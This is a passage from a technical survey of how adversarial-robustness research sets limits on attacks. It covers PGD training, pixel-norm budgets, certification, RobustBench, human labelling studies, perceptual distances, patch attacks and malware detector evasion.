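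On ImageNet, they could change a network's answer by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel value. That is an L∞ change of 1/255, the size that Goodfellow and colleagues' precision argument covers.

Researchers counted changed pixels differently in colour images, where each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Papernot and colleagues counted every changed value, up to three per pixel, while Carlini and Wagner counted each changed pixel once, since they saw no point in considering an attacker who can change a pixel's red value but not its green. An L0 budget of 30 therefore allows 10 fully altered pixels under the first method and 30 under the second.

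### Projected gradient descent

The attacks so far test a finished network. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used a fixed L∞ limit for training as well. They wrote the goal as a single formula:

minimise over θ: the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights, y is the correct label, L is the loss and S is the set of permitted changes. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. Globerson and Roweis had trained their spam filter against the worst K deletions in much the same way, but they could write the worst case as a formula. Nobody has such a formula for a deep neural network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with a search called projected gradient descent, or PGD:

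1. Start from a random point within the limit around the original picture.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss and move every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If the result is outside the permitted region, replace it with the nearest point inside. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

Suppose a pixel has the value 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, and ε is 8. The permitted values run from 92 to 108. If the search starts at 105 and moves up by 2 each time, it reaches 107 and then 109, and the projection returns the pixel to 108.

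Each pixel can be handled in this way because, under L∞, one pixel's permitted range doesn't depend on the others. The squared distance between two pictures is the sum of the squared differences in each pixel, so the nearest permitted picture is the one in which each pixel takes its own nearest permitted value, which a program finds by clipping. Each pixel must also stay between 0 and 255, so the upper limit for a pixel with the value 252 is 255 instead of 260.

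An L2 limit needs one extra calculation. If the length of the change, ‖δ‖₂, exceeds the limit ε, the program multiplies the whole change by ε/‖δ‖₂. For example, a change of (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5, so a limit of 0.25 shrinks it to (0.15, 0.2). There is no comparable shortcut for enforcing a limit such as "any picture that a person would still call a cat".

During training, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on each example and adjusted the weights to lower the loss on the altered picture. Danskin's theorem implies that this reduces the worst-case loss if the search finds the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the worst-case loss fell steadily in practice. The method requires a lot of computation, since seven attack steps add seven gradient calculations for every training example.

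The table shows the accuracy of two of their networks. ε was 0.3 for MNIST, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 8 for CIFAR-10, on a scale from 0 to 255. Later papers write the CIFAR-10 value as 8/255.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| One sign step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD as in training (40 or 7 steps) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Longest PGD search | 89.3% | 45.8% |

The longest MNIST search took 100 steps from each of 20 starting points, or 2,000 gradient calculations per digit. The longest CIFAR-10 search took 20 steps. The limit on the change, ε, is the same in every row with an attack, but the results differ, so a tester also has to report how many steps and starting points the attack used.

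Mądry and colleagues argued that more searching would not help much. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, and the final losses were similar. From this, they conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies on gradients. The reliance on gradients was an assumption about the attacker's method, separate from the limit on pixel changes.

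Training against the single sign step did not give the same protection. When ε was large, the networks learned to recognise the few kinds of change that step produces, and PGD still made them misclassify images.

### Where 0.3 and 8/255 came from

Mądry and colleagues stated both limits when describing their experiments but did not derive either one. They thought the permitted changes should capture "perceptual similarity" between images. They used L∞ because others had recently studied it as a natural choice, and said that better measures of similarity were an important subject for future work.

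They did give a numerical argument against a much larger limit, ε = 0.7, at which another paper had reported 70% accuracy. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture a uniform grey by raising black pixels and lowering white ones to 0.5, and no classifier can then tell the pictures apart. This rules out limits above 0.5 but gives no reason to choose 0.3 over 0.2 or 0.4.

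For MNIST, a limit of 0.3 is at least easy to justify. It is slightly above the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues had argued for, but nearly black pixels still stay below 0.5 and nearly white ones above it, so rounding every pixel to black or white would undo most of the attack.

The ink argument and the rounding trick don't apply to CIFAR-10, because photographs contain many intermediate shades. The precision argument doesn't justify a limit of 8/255, which is eight times the smallest step a pixel can store. The grey-picture argument would allow any limit up to 127/255. The remaining justification is the judgement that a person would still see the same object, and Mądry and colleagues reported no experiment with viewers to support it.

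Later researchers adopted the number anyway. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) presents a public ranking of defences and uses limits "established in the literature", which earlier researchers had chosen so that the correct label should stay the same. Seven entries use 0.031, or about 7.9/255, and are ranked alongside the rest. A difference that small would matter little to a viewer or an attacker.

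### Converting one limit into another

Croce and colleagues also set an L2 limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. The two limits permit very different amounts of change. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. If an attacker changes all of them by 8/255, the L2 length is

√3,072 × 8/255 = 55.4 × 0.0314 = 1.74,

about three and a half times the L2 limit. The table shows this change and three others that just reach the L2 limit.

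| Change to a CIFAR-10 picture | Largest change (L∞) | L2 length |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 values by 8 levels | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| 254 values by 8 levels | 8/255 | 0.50 |
| All 3,072 values by 2.3 levels | 2.3/255 | 0.50 |
| One value by 127 levels | 127/255 | 0.50 |

Each limit allows some changes that the other rules out. The change in the first row exceeds only the L2 limit, and the change in the last row exceeds only the L∞ limit.

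In practice, the L2 limit seems easier to defend against. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) calls it the weaker threat and compares robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or similar design. On unaltered pictures, networks built for the L2 limit averaged 3.5 percentage points less accuracy than their ordinary counterparts, and those built for the L∞ limit averaged 7.6 points less. Under attacks within their respective limits, the L2 networks averaged 76.4% accuracy and the L∞ networks averaged 53.4%.

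A change with a greater L2 length isn't always more confusing to people. On MNIST, changing every pixel by 0.3 gives an L2 length of 8.4. Mądry and colleagues also attacked their MNIST network with an L2 limit of 4.5, about half that, and noted that some of the resulting digits could confuse a person. An L2 attack can concentrate its changes on the few strokes that distinguish one digit from another.

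### Why certificates favour norms

When an attack fails, a better one may still succeed. A certificate rules this out within a region around the input by proving that the classifier's answer is the same at every point in it. This is far easier to prove for regions with a simple shape.

An L∞ limit gives each pixel its own interval, and a program can compute how these intervals change through the network. If x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2x₁ − x₂ must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. That range becomes the input to the next layer. The ranges usually get wider than necessary, so the method may fail to certify an input that is safe. One network designed for such proofs, listed by RobustBench, provably classifies 32.24% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly at 8/255, but gets only 44.73% right with no attack.

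For L2, one can calculate the most that each layer can enlarge a change, then multiply the results to get an upper bound for the whole network. Szegedy and colleagues calculated these factors for AlexNet's eight layers, and they ranged from 2.75 to 11. Their product is almost 800,000, which is far too large a bound to guarantee anything useful.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a stronger guarantee for randomised smoothing in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. This method does not require following changes through the layers, and Lecuyer and colleagues had already used it to train the first certified classifier for ImageNet. It takes any classifier, adds random noise to many copies of a picture, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. The noise follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with the same standard deviation σ for every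 pixel value.

With two possible labels, the proof is short. Suppose the classifier gives label A to a share p of the noisy copies, where p is more than half. An attacker who changes the picture by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The worst possible classifier would place its boundary at right angles to the shift, so that as many copies as possible cross it. Gaussian noise looks the same from every direction, so the damage depends only on the length of the shift compared with σ. The share of copies with label A is then still at least

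Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. This share stays above one half as long as

‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and label A given to 90% of the copies (p = 0.9), the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. If the classifier gives label A to 99% of the copies, the radius rises to 1.16. With more than two labels, the radius is σ/2 times the difference between Φ⁻¹ of the most common label's share and Φ⁻¹ of the runner-up's share. A program can only estimate these shares from samples, so the guarantee holds with a very high probability that the user chooses in advance.

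Cohen and colleagues also proved that the region can't be larger if one knows only these probabilities about the classifier. The region certified with Gaussian noise is therefore exactly an L2 ball. The norm follows from the shape of the noise, and the proof uses no assumption about attackers.

At the time, smoothing was the only method that had certified networks large enough to classify ImageNet photographs. The certified column below gives the share of pictures that Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers label correctly with a guarantee.

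| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Cohen and colleagues note that an L2 length of 1.0 can change one pixel by 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25 or 1,000 pixels by 8. If an attacker spreads the same length equally over all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour picture, each value changes by less than one level. The usual L∞ limit for ImageNet, 4/255, corresponds to an L2 length of 6.1 for a picture of that size, which is twice the largest radius in the table.

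Other kinds of noise can certify other regions. Cohen and colleagues mention earlier work that used Laplace noise to obtain an L1 guarantee. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify regions that extend further in some directions than in others, and several results on the limits of smoothing.

### Shared limits and the RobustBench ranking

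Fixed limits made it possible to compare defences from different papers. By 2020, according to Croce and colleagues, more than 3,000 papers on such attacks had appeared, and it was often unclear which defences worked. Many defences had only made the usual attacks fail. RobustBench runs the same tests on every network, with limits of 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2 on CIFAR-10.

The tests use AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the pictures that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and the fourth uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients. None of them needs tuning. RobustBench also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence, and ranks each network by the lowest accuracy that anyone has found.

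Croce and colleagues excluded networks whose gradients are zero, networks that give random answers and networks that run an optimisation for each input, because standard attacks can't test these reliably. The ranking therefore favours defences that suit a standard test. It leaves out randomised smoothing because of the rule against random answers, although Croce and colleagues acknowledged that randomness can help to produce certificates.

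The table shows how the best known result for L∞ at 8/255 has risen, using the publication dates that RobustBench lists.

| Year | Highest accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 73.71% |

The 2018 figure is for Mądry and colleagues' network, which now ranks 79th. An ordinary network with no defence classifies 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly and none under attack.

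As of late 2026, the record from 2024 still stands. Bartoldson and colleagues set it with a network trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. The network classifies 93.68% of unaltered pictures correctly. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks it first. Bunzel instead names the second-ranked entry as the most robust, with a score of 75.28% under AutoAttack alone. That entry adds a processing step to Bartoldson and colleagues' network. An attack adapted to this step lowered the score to 73.10%, below that of the original network.

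Other defences lost much more when someone tested them properly. One network from a 2020 conference paper scored 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% under an adapted attack. Four other published defences on the list scored below 2%.

Croce and colleagues called resistance to small norm-limited changes "necessary but not sufficient". Later researchers tested how well the norms matched what viewers perceive and what real attackers do.

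## Images, 2017 to 2026: testing pixel norms against viewers and attackers

A limit on pixel changes can exclude things a real attacker would do, and researchers looked for this problem by considering what attackers need. The limit can also allow changes that alter an image's correct label, which researchers tested by showing altered images to people.

### What attackers have to preserve

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues sorted attacks by how freely the attacker can choose the input.

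| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given picture with changes nobody can detect | None found |
| A given picture with any change that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match |
| Any input that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past guards |
| Any input with a certain kind of content | Spam, or banned images on social media |
| Any input at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

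In the boxing example, a pirate streams a pay-per-view match while a program compares online streams with the original. Real pirates crop the video or film a television screen. Their viewers want the stream to stay up, so they accept obvious changes as long as they can still enjoy the match. A small limit on the pixel norm would rule out both cropping and filming a screen.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers had to make undetectable changes, and found none. Subtlety would help in several of their examples, since an unnoticed attack can go on for longer. But an attacker who can't succeed with an invisible change can make a visible one, or start from a different picture.

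Well over fifty recent papers on defences nevertheless used roughly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random picture and may change it by up to ε under some norm. Many of them gave the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to confuse self-driving cars. This takes expertise and may fail in different light or from another angle. Knocking the sign over is easier and always works. Carmakers have to prepare for missing signs anyway, because wind also blows signs over.

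In the simplest attack, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Training against small pixel changes made this attack easier. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which was trained this way, misclassifies 12.7% of unaltered pictures, so the attack takes about 8 tries on average. It takes about 19 against an ordinary network with 94.78% accuracy.

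Gilmer and colleagues exempted some older security research from their criticism, including a spam paper that used an L0 limit, which caps the number of changed features. They wrote that the paper "provides a realistic justification for it". They also praised Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, who had noticed that spammers misspell suspicious words and designed a filter to handle the misspellings.

To test a different rule, they attacked Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network while requiring only that the digit stay readable. One attack changed only background pixels more than two pixels from a bright stroke. It reduced the network's accuracy to 0%, although the network had withstood every attack so far within its L∞ limit of 0.3. Another attack drew a line across the digit at a random angle. It used no information about the network and needed a median of six queries to cause an error.

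### The case for a minimal test

Goodfellow, who had helped introduce the L∞ limit, was one of Gilmer's co-authors. According to their paper, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had meant the limit as an easy-to-evaluate toy problem and had hoped its solution would carry over to other problems, but so far it had not.

A year later, Goodfellow and Mądry co-wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), which defended the toy problem. It conceded that norm limits are "highly limited" and match real threats imperfectly. But a norm makes a claim of robustness easier to refute. If a paper reports 50% accuracy at 8/255, anyone with a better attack can show that the figure is too high. It is much harder to check a claim that a classifier withstands any change a person wouldn't notice.

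They also argued that a classifier that fails under a small norm limit will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom. This follows if the real attacker can make every change the norm allows, as a pirate who controls every pixel of a video can, but not if the attacker can only put a sticker on a sign or gets very few queries. Even for the pirate, the argument only shows that passing the norm test is a minimum requirement, not that the network with the higher score will catch more pirates.

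Carlini and colleagues gave two further reasons that don't depend on attackers. The first is that random testing can miss rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing it, but a deliberate search for the worst case might find it. The second reason is scientific. Changes that reduce a classifier to guessing often don't affect people, which suggests that people and classifiers make decisions differently. For both purposes, ε only has to be small enough that the correct answer stays the same, and it doesn't have to represent anyone's effort.

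### Harmless changes with large norms

Members of Mądry's group had already tested one kind of change that pixel norms leave out. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated pictures by up to 30° and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width. If (u, v) is a pixel's position relative to the centre, the attack moves it to

(u cos θ − v sin θ + a, u sin θ + v cos θ + b),

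where θ is the angle and a and b are the horizontal and vertical shifts. The attacker has only three numbers to choose, so Engstrom and colleagues could simply try 31 angles and 5 shifts in each direction, or 775 versions of each picture.

| Pictures | Training | Unaltered | One random version | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST | Against L∞ changes | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
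| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Against L∞ changes | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |

Training against L∞ changes barely helped on CIFAR-10 and made the MNIST network much worse. The attack needed only ten random versions of each picture, and no access to the network's weights, to reduce the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 20.1%.

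Following the gradient worked less well. After 200 steps, the same network still had 62.7% accuracy, because the loss rises and falls many times as the picture rotates and the search gets stuck on a low peak. A tester who relied on gradient search here would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness, even though Mądry and colleagues had found that PGD, a gradient method, reliably gets close to the worst case within an L∞ limit.

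A viewer would notice a 30° tilt but still recognise the object. Measured by pixel norms, though, even slight movements produce very large distances. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured two of Engstrom's pictures, a dog and a horse that still looked much like the originals. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 pixel values had changed. The L2 distance was at least 15.8 and the L∞ distance at least 0.87, about 32 and 28 times the usual CIFAR-10 limits. Raising the limits to include such pictures wouldn't work, because an L∞ limit of 0.87 would also let the attacker turn every picture a uniform grey.

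Changes of colour and texture raise the same problem. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) tested attacks that made such changes with no norm limit. 598 online workers saw pairs of pictures for three seconds, one real and one altered to fool a classifier, and picked the more realistic one. They picked the altered picture 47.6% of the time when its colours had changed and 43.3% when its texture had, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the two apart.

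### Small changes that alter the correct answer

To study the opposite problem, Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people to label digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Each participant saw 25 pictures that were all unaltered, all altered to fool only a network, or all altered to fool people as well. The two altered versions were about equally far from the original under the chosen norm.

| Size of the change | Unaltered | Altered to fool a network | Altered to fool people too |
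|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 4 to 5% of a digit's pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, 6 on CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, 0.1 on CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The figures are the participants' average accuracy. For the L0 test, a team member changed about 35 pixels by hand in each of 75 digits. Papernot and colleagues' attack had changed about as many pixels per digit but left the digits readable. The number of changed pixels therefore did not predict whether people would still see the same digit.

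The photograph results are less relevant to the limits that became standard. An L2 distance of 6 is twelve times the RobustBench limit, and an L∞ distance of 0.1 is about three times the limit of 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledged that smaller limits might not allow changes that fool people.

Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported that classifiers trained to ignore changes within a norm limit were more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter the true label but not the classifier's answer. If the limit permits such changes, training a classifier to ignore everything within it teaches the classifier to make mistakes.

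In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) measured this on MNIST. Their program took an image of a digit, searched for the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and altered the original to look more like it. One of the team also edited 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with ordinary ones. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them chose the same new label.

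| Limit | Program | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| L0, about 26 pixels on average | 55% | not reported |
| L∞, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Within the limit of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues had used, a person with an image editor could turn about a quarter of the digits into different ones. With a limit of 0.4, the person could do this to almost all of them.

Zhang and colleagues had proved that their network, a certified defence, gives the original label to at least 87% of test digits, however an attacker changes them within an L∞ distance of 0.4. On these 50 hand-edited digits, its labels matched the human labellers' only 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it counts the original label as right even when the edited picture shows something else.

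Stronger defences generally did worse on this test. As Tramèr and colleagues raised the L∞ limit used in training, their networks agreed with people less often on the relabelled digits. On relabelled digits changed within a limit of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, and Mądry and colleagues' network never did. Both figures come from few digits, because most attempts at that limit had failed to change people's answers.

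The same conflict arises with photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple, which took an L2 change of 19. Random noise of the same L2 size is imperceptible. To avoid calling the pineapple a goldfinch without also responding to noise, a classifier has to treat some changes of that size differently from others.

Neither result settles whether 8/255 is too large for CIFAR-10. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. AutoAttack made their record-setting network misclassify 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions of those pictures, then the unaltered ones. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions. The people gave the original label to about 64% of the attacked pictures, and their accuracy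 was 25% lower than on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%.

Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the attacked pictures as invalid, meaning that the original label no longer fitted. They counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most labellers made the same mistake as the network, because the picture now seemed to show a different object. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

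The estimate of human accuracy is weak because it comes from only three labellers, who were from the research team. The pictures are also tiny, and people sometimes misread the unaltered ones. On the other hand, the attack targeted the network, so an attack aimed at people could push their accuracy below 90%.

Bartoldson and colleagues found a similar ceiling by training networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitting a curve to the results. The curve levels off near 90% accuracy under attack, even with unlimited data and computing. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. Their own network reached 73.71%, about 16 points below the ceiling.

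The same ε becomes a worse test as networks become more robust. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work by Gaziv and colleagues, who found that pictures made to attack a robust network fool people more easily than pictures made to attack an ordinary one. Meaningless noise fools an ordinary network, so an attack can succeed without changing what the picture shows. As networks learn to ignore noise, more of the attacks that still succeed involve changes that matter to people too.

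### Distances based on perception

One remedy is a distance that reflects what people see, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that a perfect one would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. If a distance always put two pictures of the same kind of object closer together than two pictures of different kinds, one labelled example of each kind would be enough to classify any new picture by finding the nearest example. A limit based on an imperfect distance can still be useful, but it will exclude some changes that leave the kind of object the same, allow some that alter it, or both.

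Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used a distance called LPIPS, which compares how a neural network responds to two pictures. It feeds both through a network, such as AlexNet, and records the values that each layer produces. It rescales those values so that no position or layer dominates, and strings them together into a vector φ(x). The distance is then

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂.

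This is still an L2 length, but of a change in the network's internal values. It is harder to work with than a pixel norm, because no simple clipping or rescaling returns a picture to the permitted region. One of Laidlaw and colleagues' attacks therefore maximises

loss − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε).

The penalty is zero while the altered picture x′ is within the limit and grows as x′ moves further outside it. The attack tries different values of λ to find a strong change that stays within the limit.

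To check LPIPS against human judgement, they showed online workers an original and an altered picture for one second each, with a quarter-second gap, and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven kinds of attack at several strengths. Attacks whose pictures were more often called different also had larger average LPIPS distances, with a correlation of 0.94. Pixel L2 did worse than LPIPS, even when LPIPS used a network with random weights.

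The behavioural experiment in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) gave less encouraging results. It tested changes that people can only just notice, and neither pixel norms nor distances between networks' internal values matched people's judgements. The pixel 3-norm, which is rarely used, came closest, but even that left a lot of variation. These results are compatible with those of Laidlaw and colleagues, who compared averages over many pictures. A distance can rank attacks correctly on average and still misjudge individual pictures, whereas a budget has to work for each picture.

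Neural networks that measure the distance between images can be fooled, as other neural networks can. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) tested metrics used to pick which of two distorted pictures was closer to an original, and barely visible changes to one of the distorted pictures could reverse the result. A limit on perceptual distance may therefore exclude changes that nobody would see.

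Older formulas have similar problems. SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure, gives 1 for identical pictures. Sharif and colleagues found that it gave 0.36 for the slightly moved horse, but 0.89 for two pictures of different animals. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) offers a public database of human ratings and tests fifteen such measures as possible replacements for the norms.

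### Wasserstein distance

Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, treats each picture's brightness as a pile of sand. The distance between two pictures is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves.

If the only white pixel in a black image has value 1 and moves one place to the right, the L1 change is 2, the L2 change is about 1.41 and the L∞ change is 1. All three are the same if it moves ten places. The Wasserstein distance is 1 for the first move and 10 for the second, so it distinguishes a small shift from a large one.

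Croce and colleagues list limits on this distance among the attempts to get closer to human perception. But the basic version can only compare images with the same total brightness, so it can't measure a change that makes the whole picture brighter. In the behavioural experiment in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, neither this distance nor the pixel norms matched what people notice.

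### Training against one budget and attacking with another

A defender could also combine several simple limits in training. Laidlaw and colleagues compared this with training against a single limit, using 100 of ImageNet's categories. They tested five attacks: L∞, L2, changes to a picture's compressed JPEG form, small displacements of pixels, and shifts of colour. They set the strengths so that people noticed the attacks about equally often. The table shows accuracy under each attack, and the last row counts only pictures classified correctly under all five.

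| Attack | Trained against L∞ | Trained against L2 | Trained against LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 75.3% | 72.6% |
| L∞ | 55.7% | 46.1% | 45.0% |
| L2 | 3.7% | 41.0% | 37.7% |
| JPEG | 10.8% | 56.6% | 53.0% |
| Displaced pixels | 4.6% | 22.8% | 51.3% |
| Shifted colours | 37.5% | 31.2% | 45.1% |
| All five | 0.5% | 12.3% | 32.5% |

L∞ training gave some protection against shifted colours and very little against the other three unfamiliar attacks. L2 training protected much better against unfamiliar attacks. Perceptual training did best overall, although it had used none of the five attacks. However, it did not make the network robust within the perceptual budget used in training, where the strongest LPIPS attack reduced accuracy to 2.4%.

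Training against several attacks at once had mixed results. On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a network against whichever of four attacks was most damaging for each picture. It classified 21.4% of pictures correctly under all four, compared with 1.0% for L∞ training alone and 27.8% for the best perceptual training. But its accuracy under L∞ attacks was only 25.7%, compared with 49.0% for L∞ training, and the strongest LPIPS attack reduced its accuracy to 1.1%. Training also took about four times as long as perceptual training.

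*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) argues that testing against a single, simply defined type of change is probably not enough. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, therefore proposed a suite of attacks that developers should keep out of training. They give the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on earlier ads. The suite contains L1 changes, JPEG changes, elastic warping, and artificial fog, snow and striped noise, all adjusted to cause errors.

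For each attack, the score is

100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at six strengths) / (sum of the best accuracies from training against that attack).

A score of 100 means the network does as well as networks trained against that attack. The table shows the results as Kang and colleagues raised the L∞ limit used in training in steps of 1/255.

| L∞ limit in training | Accuracy without an attack | Score against L∞ | Average score on the suite |
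|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training with a small L∞ limit tripled the score on unfamiliar attacks, which supports Carlini and colleagues' view that the toy problem is a useful exercise. When the limit rose above about 8, the network kept improving against L∞ attacks up to 16 but got worse against the others. The best L2 training reached 50.7 on the suite.

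Using the suite still requires choosing a strength for each attack. Kang and colleagues set the maximum strength at the point where a classifier's accuracy fell below 25% even after training against that attack, or where the pictures began to confuse people. Both criteria depend on how hard the picture is to classify, not on how much work the attacker does.

Whether any of this protection is worthwhile depends on how often attackers appear and what they do. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a calculation in which one defence is worthwhile only if at least 7.1% of inputs are attacks of the expected type. The same calculation can be done for the CIFAR-10 networks that Engstrom and colleagues tested. L∞ training lowered accuracy by 12.4 points on unaltered pictures and raised it by 3.2 points against rotations and shifts. Attackers using rotations and shifts would therefore have to supply about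 79% of all inputs before the L∞-trained network made fewer mistakes than the one without that training.

Pixel norms are still the usual measure of attack strength. The accuracy curves in Scionis and colleagues (2026) measure the change to an image with L0, L1, L2 or L∞, so they show how accurate a network remains under larger pixel changes but not when the picture is tilted. Convenience also affects the choice of norm. Bar Tal, Haviv and Bermano (2023), in *OMG-ATTACK*, used an L1 limit partly because it lets an attack concentrate on important regions and partly because their training did not converge under L∞.

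### Patches limited by area

Some attackers can't edit the image's pixels directly and have to put something in front of the camera. A common budget for this case limits the area of a patch, such as a sticker, but allows any pattern inside it.

A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers 5% of a 224 by 224 picture. Its pixels can change by the full brightness range of 0 to 1, so the L∞ change can be 1 and the L2 change can reach 87. An L0 limit of 2,500 pixels would permit the patch, but it would also permit 2,500 scattered dots, which an attacker couldn't apply to a sign as a sticker. Requiring the changed pixels to form one block makes the limit a closer match for a physical object.

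A patch doesn't have to be subtle, because a viewer may plainly see a sticker on a sign and still recognise the sign. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore leave patches out of their perceptual budget. Kang and colleagues note that attacks with patches or altered eyeglass frames require someone to make an object, and that each suits only certain kinds of picture.

The area of a patch measures little of the attacker's work. A larger sticker costs hardly more to print than a small one. It is harder to design a pattern that still works when the light, angle or distance changes, and a smaller patch may make this more difficult. Area matters more if a bystander might become suspicious, but then the attacker has to fool the bystander as well. Gilmer and colleagues expect an intruder facing both a camera and a guard to prefer a good prosthetic disguise to patterned glasses that fool only the camera.

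They make a similar point about drivers who want to avoid traffic cameras. A driver could print a pattern that makes software misread the number plate, but a person reviewing the photograph would still read it correctly. Simulated mud or a retractable cover would defeat both the software and the reviewer. A cover hides the entire plate, so a test that allows changes to only a small area would exclude it.

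## Malware, fraud and network traffic, 2013 to 2026: from feature counts to working attacks

Malware has to get past a detector and still run on the victim's computer, and limiting the number of changed features doesn't guarantee that it will. In their 2013 attack on PDF detectors, Biggio and colleagues dealt with this by letting the attacker add keywords but not remove them. Later researchers altered the files themselves and tested whether they still worked. Others kept to feature vectors but gave each kind of change its own weight.

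### Testing the altered file

In 2016 Xu, Qi and Evans attacked two PDF malware detectors by adding and removing parts of the tree of objects inside each file. They used genetic programming, which starts with random changes, keeps the variants that best evade the detector, and changes those again. They ran the altered files in a sandbox, an isolated system that records what a file does, to check that the malicious network activity still took place.

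Pierazzi and colleagues, who compared attacks from ten earlier papers, list two purposes for the norm limit in image attacks. It keeps the picture from turning into something else, and it keeps the change from being noticed. The PDF attack has equivalent checks that don't count features. The sandbox shows that the file is still malicious, and the file looks normal enough if a PDF reader can open it.

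The table shows how researchers kept other kinds of altered malware working, and which simple clean-up step might defeat each attack.

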